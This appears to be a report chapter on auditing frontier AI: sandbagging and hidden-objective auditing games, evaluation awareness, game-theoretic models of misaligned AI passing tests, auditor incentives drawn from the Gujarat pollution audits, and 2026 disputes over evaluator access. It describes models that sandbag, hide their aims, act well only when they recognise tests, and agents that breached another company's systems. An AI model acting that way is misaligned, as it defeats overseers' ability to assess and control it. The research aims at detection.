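Failing to catch models that don't hide their aims would have been a serious flaw in the audit, but catching them is little evidence that it would catch models that do. A saboteur that conceals its aims is presumably at least as hard to catch, so the same audit should do no better against one. AuditBench suggests that the difference can be large, since behaviours were harder to find in models trained more strongly not to confess. Treutlein and colleagues themselves expect more difficulty with models that make only subtle mistakes, and with models that behave well whenever they notice an audit.

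An audit that catches only overt flaws can still be useful. In the running example, such an audit might catch every unsafe system that doesn't hide its flaws, miss every one that does, and pass 95% of safe systems. If a third of unsafe systems hide their flaws, 13% of the systems that pass are unsafe, which is below the 25% limit for clearance. The limit is exceeded only if more than about 74% of unsafe systems hide their flaws. Nobody can yet estimate how many unsafe real models do so.

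### Models that underperform on purpose

A model *sandbags* when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its capabilities. This could make a dangerous model look too weak to do harm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a game led by the UK's AI Security Institute to test whether auditors can detect sandbagging.

A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on at least one set of tasks unless the input contained a trigger. The red team could use the trigger to prove that these models had the missing ability. The other three were benign, although two of them behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging, assigning at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

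In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't retrain the models. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign models. It also wrote that it was confident only one of the five should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one benign model, but its suspicion of the other sandbagger fell too low to count as a detection. Its score rose from one correct verdict in five to two.

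In both phases, the blue team was more likely to trust a sandbagger than a benign model. If these rates held generally, a favourable verdict would be evidence of sandbagging. But five models and one team are too few to establish that, and the team probably exaggerated its suspicions because it needed 90% to win. In a trial round, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model. Even so, the main game gives auditors no reason to rely on these methods against a determined developer.

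The researchers studied ten methods, three of them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging:

| Method | Type of access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | black-box | missed one sandbagger and cast suspicion on benign models |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | black-box | very unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | black-box | unreliable |
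| Probes for deception in internal activity | white-box | pointed to one sandbagger, but with false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | white-box | about as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to internal activity (after the game) | white-box | ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders, which pick out concepts in internal activity (after the game) | white-box | promising, but unclear whether they would have changed the outcome |
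| Training on a correct answer from the same test | training | restored full performance in both sandbaggers, with some false alarms |
| Training on a different test | training | worked on broad sandbagging but not on selective sandbagging |
| Training against refusals | training | no improvement in the sandbaggers |

Training on the same test worked best and needed only a single correct example. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the tasks where the second sandbagger underperformed, but the researchers confirmed the result later. The training also raised one benign model's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points, so a gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

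An auditor of dangerous capabilities may not need that proof, because it could train every model this way before the test and judge the resulting score. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still important, because a model that sandbags may also deceive in other ways. It adds that the training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers can't always train the model. A model that sandbags for its own reasons may also be harder to unlock than these artificial ones.

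### What each kind of access adds

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets them see all of its internal activity, weights and architecture. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

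The games give each kind a different record:

| Access | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | overt sabotage and many of AuditBench's hidden behaviours | sandbagging |
| White-box | one sandbagger and the easier AuditBench models | the harder AuditBench models |
| Permission to train the model | restoring abilities that a model had withheld | telling sandbaggers from benign models |
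| Training data and documents | the hidden objective | not tested in the other games |

The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, but black-box methods did badly against sandbagging, largely because the tasks differ. A hidden behaviour shows up in the outputs once the auditor finds the right situation, but a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model can't do the task or is holding back. Some black-box tools also require more access than a customer has, since ordinary chat products don't let users write the start of the model's answer.

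White-box tools had a modest effect in AuditBench. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 points. However, even limited internal access can improve capability tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs can estimate its performance directly instead of sampling many answers. It also notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

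To measure the value of access, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the model's internals. The value of access depended on the task. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for checking whether a developer had reported a model's real answers. For detecting lies by language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and further access didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

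Most of the models in these experiments were tiny classifiers, and only the lie detection experiments used large language models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who can't get deeper access should sometimes bargain for more queries and computing power instead, though these would be a poor substitute when the auditor doubts the developer's honesty.

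Outside researchers can get deep access of one kind without basic access of another. Those who investigated how OpenAI's agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices but, according to Goyal and colleagues, couldn't query the main model involved.

### Whether models recognise tests

A model that recognises tests could behave well during them and badly afterwards, without any help from its developer. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to recognise tests, known as *evaluation awareness*, in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which ones came from tests.

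The study scored models by how often they would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. The most recent models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so later ones may well score higher.

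Those scores measure what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model mentioned a test in 20% of cases at first and 80% by the end of its training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

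It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews two studies from 2026. One found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. The other found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These findings are mildly reassuring about present models, but an average across ordinary models is weak evidence about the rare one with a reason to mislead its testers.

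The same paper describes a case where white-box access helped. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

Evaluation awareness has already kept one audit from reaching a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was honest, but an audit regime needs to state what happens when an auditor reaches no verdict. If the developer can still release the system, a model that makes its test results unreliable is treated the same as one that passes.

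### When the developer doesn't know

The menu in the running example works because developers know whether their systems are safe. Suppose instead that they know no more than the auditor, so each gives its system a 70% chance of being safe. If unsafe systems pass the deep test 60% of the time, every developer expects an 84.5% chance of passing, whether or not its system is safe. All of them choose the deep test if the penalty for failing is below about 416, and all choose the light check if it is higher, so no penalty separates developers with safe systems from those with unsafe ones.

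With a lower penalty, the menu does no better than a compulsory test. Disclosure fails in the same way, because even if an honest developer publishes everything it has, readers won't learn what the developer has missed.

An honest developer that doesn't know whether its model is safe has no reason to obstruct the audit. It should want the answer too, and may readily provide training data, internal access and staff. The model itself may instead conceal any danger. Deposits and fines don't deter a model, and the only consequence that affects its behavior may be whether people deploy it.

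To do this, a model only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, much as a car with a defeat device does during an emissions test (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). It doesn't need feelings or real desires.

### Hiding which tasks are tests

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024) models what an auditor can learn from an AI that plans ahead in this way. The AI in the model is either aligned or misaligned, and it can act well or badly on each task. It gets nothing unless it is deployed. A deployed misaligned AI gains *R* by acting badly and loses 1 by acting well.

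Tests are worthless if the AI can recognise them, because a misaligned AI will act well in tests and badly once deployed. The proposed remedy, *imperfect recall*, is for the auditor to make tests look exactly like real tasks and erase the AI's memory of each one, for instance by running fresh copies. The AI then can't tell whether it is in a test, so it has to act well with the same probability *p* on every task.

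Suppose the auditor deploys the AI only if it acts well in all *N* tests. A misaligned AI can expect

*p*ᴺ × [*R*(1 − *p*) − *p*],

which is the chance that it passes every test, multiplied by what it then gains from deployment. The best *p* for the AI is *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). Here are the results for two values of *R*:

| Number of tests | *R* = 1: acts well | *R* = 1: passes every test | *R* = 9: acts well | *R* = 9: passes every test |
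|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | almost never | 88% | 0.2% |

The paper calls the falling pass rates the *screening effect*. A misaligned AI never acts well more than *R*/(*R* + 1) of the time, because acting well more often would make deployment worth less than nothing to it. With enough tests, it is therefore almost certain to reveal itself. There is also a *disciplining effect*. A misaligned AI that passes the tests keeps acting well with the same probability, because it can't tell that they are over.

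Discipline can even be more valuable than screening. In the running example, where good behaviour is worth 100 to the public and bad behaviour costs 300, an AI that acts well more than 75% of the time is worth deploying even if it is misaligned. When *R* is 9, an auditor could run a great many tests and clear any AI that acts well in just under 90% of them. A misaligned AI would then act well about 90% of the time, and the public would gain

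0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300) = 88

per developer on average, compared with 70 from clearing only aligned systems. This would be a terrible policy if a single bad act could cause a catastrophe, and in that case the model also favours screening.

The auditor can get more than 70 only if it can commit to its rule in advance. Otherwise, if misaligned AIs behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the auditor would deploy them whatever the tests showed, so they would have no reason to behave well. Screening does not require this commitment. An auditor could also keep the AI uncertain without erasing its memory, by choosing the number of tests at random, but Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't help unless the auditor can commit.

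### When more tests add nothing

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should use game theory in this way to check the reasoning behind their safety claims. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it will then use 10,000 times. It deploys the assistant only if no test reveals a deliberate security hole. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. What the company can conclude from a clean record depends on what it assumes about a misaligned assistant:

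| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Security holes if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks regardless | 0.004% | under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Picks the best rate for its goal, but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The same 1,000 clean tests are close to proof of safety in the first row and worthless in the last. In the middle row, more tests would hardly change the 37%, because the assistant would respond by sabotaging less often. They would still reduce the damage, and doubling them would halve the number of security holes. (Chen and colleagues get stronger screening because their misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than always behave well, whereas this one doesn't mind either way.)

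An AI that only sometimes recognises whether it is being tested is harder to analyse. If it can expect an unmistakable sign of real use at some point, it can behave well until that sign appears, and so pass every test, however many there are. If tests are more likely than real use to contain clues that reveal which is which, the AI may treat the absence of clues as a sign of real use, misbehave, and get caught. In Chen and colleagues' model, screening still works if every clue that the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

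The models in EvalDetectBench could often tell present tests from real use. They scored below 100%, so they made some mistakes, but an average score can't show whether some real situations can always be recognised as real. Auditors could make tests more like real use by building them from records of it. They would also have to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs. In a variant of the coding example, the assistant can do harm that evaluators can't distinguish from honest work, and no number of realistic tests would expose it.

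## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good test can't separate safe systems from unsafe ones if the auditor misreports the result. The earlier calculations assumed honest reporting, including the one in which testing cost less when developers ordered it themselves. But an auditor that hopes for another contract from the same developer gains from a favourable report, so it may pass a system that failed the test.

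### How leniency weakens a good test

In the running example, 30% of systems are unsafe, and the better test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose the auditor also passes half the systems that fail. Unsafe systems then get a favourable report 60% of the time and safe ones 97.5% of the time. The chance that a system with a favourable report is unsafe rises from 8.3% to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.975) = 0.18 ÷ 0.8625 = 20.9%.

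The table shows the results at other levels of leniency, assuming every system with a favourable report gets clearance. Unsafe systems pass the weaker test 60% of the time.

| Failed systems that the auditor passes | Better test: unsafe share of cleared systems | Better test: public's gain per developer | Weaker test: unsafe share of cleared systems | Weaker test: public's gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
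| None | 8.3% | 48.5 | 21.3% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 11.2% | 41.7 | 22.3% | 9.3 |
| 25% | 15.1% | 31.4 | 23.8% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 20.9% | 14.3 | 26.0% | −3.8 |
| 75% | 25.8% | −2.9 | 28.1% | −11.9 |
| All | 30.0% | −20.0 | 30.0% | −20.0 |

The better test does more harm than good once the auditor passes about 71% of failures, and the weaker test does so at 38%.

Leniency also undermines a menu of tests. With an honest auditor and the better test, almost any penalty for failing keeps unsafe developers away from the deep test. If the auditor reports a pass for half the systems that fail, the penalty has to be 100 to deter them. If it reports a pass for all of them, no penalty works, because it is never imposed.

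### Certifiers that profit by revealing little

An auditor can also withhold information without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can find out a seller's quality, charges a fee, and decides in advance what it will disclose. In some markets in this model, a certifier with no competitors reveals only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and captures much of the value of the trade.

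The four developers from the disclosure example, whose systems are worth 100, 30, 10 and 0, show why. Suppose the certifier sells a certificate that proves only that the developer bought it. If customers assume the worst of any developer without a certificate, they pay nothing for an uncertified system and 35, the average value, for a certified one. Every developer, including the one with the worthless system, will then pay up to 35 for the certificate, so the certifier can collect 140. If it instead published each system's exact value for a single fee, it could collect at most about 87, because only the best developer would pay that much.

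When some systems are harmful, a certifier has to reject enough of them to keep its certificate credible. In the running example, clearing certified systems makes sense as long as no more than 25% of them are unsafe. A certifier that wanted to sell as many certificates as possible to 1,000 developers could therefore certify all 700 safe systems and 233 of the 300 unsafe ones.

Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since sellers of the best goods will pay for a certificate that sets them apart. But this requires customers to reward higher quality. If they don't, the most lenient certifier may win the business, as in the earlier example of competing auditors.

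Credit ratings are the best-known case of competition for clients lowering standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid rating agencies to grade them. Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* how a bank that couldn't get the top grade from one agency would go to a more compliant one. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

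*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reviews two studies that suggest commercial pressure affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at the same rating agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged debt packages more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

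### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

The rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

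The experiment covered 473 plants, and put about half of them into a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
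- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems:

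| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit in re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants reported as within the limit | 84% | 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit in re-checks | 56% | 61% |

Under the old system, 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors reported roughly 65% of violations as compliant under the old system and about 14% after the reform. If AI auditors passed systems that failed the test at these rates, the public's gain from the better test in the running example would be about 4 per developer under the old system and 39 under the new one.

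In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and firms reported more violations when they worked under the reformed rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it.

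The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed above the limit. Those plants also risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Better information seems to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where serious consequences were likely, so honest AI auditors may not make developers more careful if a bad report has little consequence for them.

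Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

#### Which changes did the work

The reformed plants got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Without re-checks, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

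There is more evidence about accuracy pay, which began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution had been falling at the reformed plants, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay started. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also found tentative signs that re-checks had a separate effect, since recently re-checked audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the old system.

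J-PAL reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed price. An AI regime that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on getting the results of the full set of reforms.

#### Re-checking an AI audit

Re-checks would also be harder to arrange for AI. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but repeating an audit of a frontier model could take as much time and access as the original. A regulator could instead give auditors a model with a planted flaw, as researchers do in blind auditing games, and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) on contracts in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. For AI, the difficulty would be making the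 flawed model look like a real product.

The less likely re-checks are to expose a false report, the larger the penalty must be to deter one. If passing an unsafe system brings an auditor 10 in future business, and re-checks expose a fifth of false reports, the auditor must lose more than 50 when caught for false reports to be unprofitable. Changing auditors frequently might waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where it takes time to get to know a client, as it surely does with a frontier developer.

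### Paying auditors to be vigilant

An honest auditor may still do shallow work, because good tests are expensive. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how a government could pay private auditors to invest in better tests when it can't see which of them have done so. In the model, AI companies can see which auditors have invested, and some behave safely only when they face one that has.

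In the main version, a careful auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and loses 1 before any government payment. A careless auditor detects nothing and breaks even. Suppose the government has 1.2 to spend on each audit, and companies behave safely only under a careful auditor:

| Payment rule | Careful auditor's profit | Careless auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
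| 1.2 only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, but withdrawn if it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards carelessness. The bounty in the second row doesn't make careful auditing more profitable either, because a careful auditor deters the behaviour it would be paid for catching. Only the third rule makes careful auditing more profitable here. The paper calls bounties *adversarial incentives* and the third rule *vigilant incentives*.

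In the paper's simulation, 50 auditors and 50 companies gradually copied their more successful peers. With bounties, no auditors invested in good tests in the long run, and companies behaved as if there were no audits. With vigilant incentives, many auditors did invest, and companies became safer where the risks were high. Mixing the two kinds of payment made the vigilant incentives less effective.

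Vigilant incentives work slowly in an industry where every company is unsafe. In that case, an auditor keeps the payment only if it catches both of two competing companies, and even a careful auditor does so only 36% of the time. A payment of 1.2 is too small to make careful auditing worth its cost. A payment above about 2.8 would be enough, but the paper finds that higher payments also encourage strict auditing where risks are low, which slows harmless development.

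The rule also requires the government to discover what auditors missed. That may be possible for frequent, visible failures but is much harder for rare disasters or harms that take years to appear. By the time the rating agencies' mistakes were discovered, withdrawing a yearly payment would have been a small punishment. The model also covers only auditors' effort, so it leaves out auditors that find a danger and conceal it to please a client.

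### Licensed private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market for regulation. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could penalise it. Regulators would compete to find better methods and could lose their licences if they failed to achieve the required outcomes.

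*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents such markets as a way to bring private investment and innovation into regulation. Hadfield argues that governments are poorly placed to write detailed rules because most of what they know about advanced AI is what companies have chosen to tell them. Hadfield also proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose the tests they had run and the risks they knew about. The register would also help governments judge whether the private regulators were doing their job.

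Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a voluntary version. Developers could seek certification from a licensed verification organisation and would get partial protection from liability in return.

Scholl objects that these organisations would do the minimum the government required and compete for clients on speed and cost. The rating agencies had government approval too, and it didn't prevent their failures. Customers might not demand stricter checks either. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on other people, so some buyers might prefer a lightly checked product with more features. Fathom's version seems especially weak to Scholl because a verifier could punish a developer only by cutting off its own revenue.

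Scholl considers randomly assigning auditors as a remedy but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This seems too pessimistic, because auditors who no longer compete for clients can still compete on accuracy. They did in Gujarat, where the most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. A regulator could also assign more work to auditors with good records. For AI, the regulator would first need a reliable way to measure accuracy, such as planted models.

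Supporters of licensing can also reply that a licence works much like a vigilant incentive, since it is valuable only until the holder misses something serious. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more under Gujarat's old system, but this reward wasn't enough to keep most reports honest.

But the threat to withdraw a licence has to be credible. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a government might be even more reluctant to close one. Smaller penalties, such as reduced fees or fewer assignments, would be easier to impose.

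### Public and private auditors

A government auditor has no clients to lose, but it may have too few skilled staff. Gujarat brought in private auditors because government inspections seemed to have failed. In Bova's model, when the government is unsure how dangerous AI is, private auditors balance reducing risk and avoiding unnecessary regulation better than the government would by regulating companies directly, though it still has to monitor the industry closely.

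*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studies nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommends dividing AI audits between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and safety claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle reviews of governance and security, as well as tests that only query the model. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public staff, based on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety.

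This division puts public auditors where a lenient report would do the most damage, but it requires governments to recruit the people AI companies most want to hire. If they can't, they could use a cheaper arrangement like the one tested in Gujarat, in which private auditors do most of the work while an independent body assigns them and re-checks a sample. Public auditors may also face political pressure, which neither random assignment nor central payment would remove.

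### Who pays AI evaluators

In late 2026, AI evaluation resembled Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new laws on evaluators, said some evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

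That worry applies even to evaluators that take no fees. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems, relies on donations. It has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. It still needs companies to give it access, and a company can withdraw that access more easily than a plant in Gujarat could dismiss an assigned auditor.

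Companies may also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Readers can take such conditions into account when evaluators disclose them, but few evaluation reports describe the terms of their contracts. In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company give several groups the same access as its own safety staff, which would make it harder for the company to hide a bad result by replacing the evaluator that found it.

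*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties that could bias an evaluator, such as dependence on a single client, shares in an AI company, or the hope of a job there. It proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. A contribution of 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million per company.

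Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists have endorsed pooled payment. Siegel-Singh draws the same lesson from the rating agencies as Scholl. A pooled fund would cover two of the four changes made in Gujarat, assigning auditors and paying them centrally. It would still need a way to re-check evaluators' work and reward accuracy. Companies could regain influence by reducing their contributions after an unwelcome report, so the payments would have to be compulsory or fixed for several years.

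### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside evaluator also depends on employees to explain the company's records and point out what is missing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily this cooperation can break down.

METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, soon afterwards. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

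Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was his job, and that he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

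Wang says OpenAI instead accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three fear that the dismissals will discourage colleagues from working with outsiders, and Balesni and Korbak worry that OpenAI will use them as a reason to withdraw from METR.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each researcher had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work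 with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave no more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but this mainly reflects their existing distrust of the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it won't disclose, since employers usually keep personnel matters private. The effect on the remaining staff may be similar either way, because employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired have reason to say less.

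An audit contract could reduce this uncertainty by stating what employees may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel through which evaluators could report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. This protection could also cover employees who help evaluators. OpenAI said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks.

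## Audit regimes in law and in practice

In November 2026, OpenAI named the outside assessors it had promised two months earlier. Its agreements with them added to a mix of laws, voluntary commitments and private contracts about who may examine frontier AI systems. At the end of 2026, the main American and European arrangements let developers release a system without an outside auditor's permission. This came close to clearing safe and unsafe developers alike by default, and gave them little reason to prove that their systems were safe.

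The table compares the main regimes. In a developer-led regime, the company initiates the audit and sets most of the terms. In a mixed regime, an outside body also sets some terms or can intervene later.

| Regime | Who chooses the tests | Choice of packages | Outside auditor's access | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (mixed) | Developer, within the Code's standards | None, though a developer can comply without signing | Enough to test the model properly | EU AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Possible restriction, recall or fine |
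| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (developer-led) | Developer | None | Whatever the developer grants | State agency and public | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 (mixed) | State-approved private certifier | Seek a certificate or go without | Set by the certifier | Certifier and state | No certificate, so no liability protection |
| White House Accord (developer-led) | Company and its auditor | None | Whatever the company grants | Committee of the company's board | Company promises to fix problems |
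| Anthropic's terms for METR (developer-led) | METR | None | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Public, after redactions | No stated consequence |
| OpenAI's pilot (developer-led) | Assessors, within an agreed scope | None | Selected models, records and staff | Mostly public, after redactions | No stated consequence |

Illinois' SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028, comes closest to an auditor-led design.

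### Laws that rely on publication

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

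These laws partly repair one weakness of voluntary disclosure. A developer that never let outsiders test its model can no longer go unnoticed among those that simply didn't mention the subject. But a developer can still get away with running ten private tests and describing only the best one, unless a reader finds out about the other nine.

The fines also punish the wrong conduct if the aim is to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Under SB 53, a developer pays up to $1 million per violation for making a false statement or breaking its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company covered by these duties. A developer that truthfully reports a dangerous model pays nothing. The design lacks someone outside the company to check the evidence.

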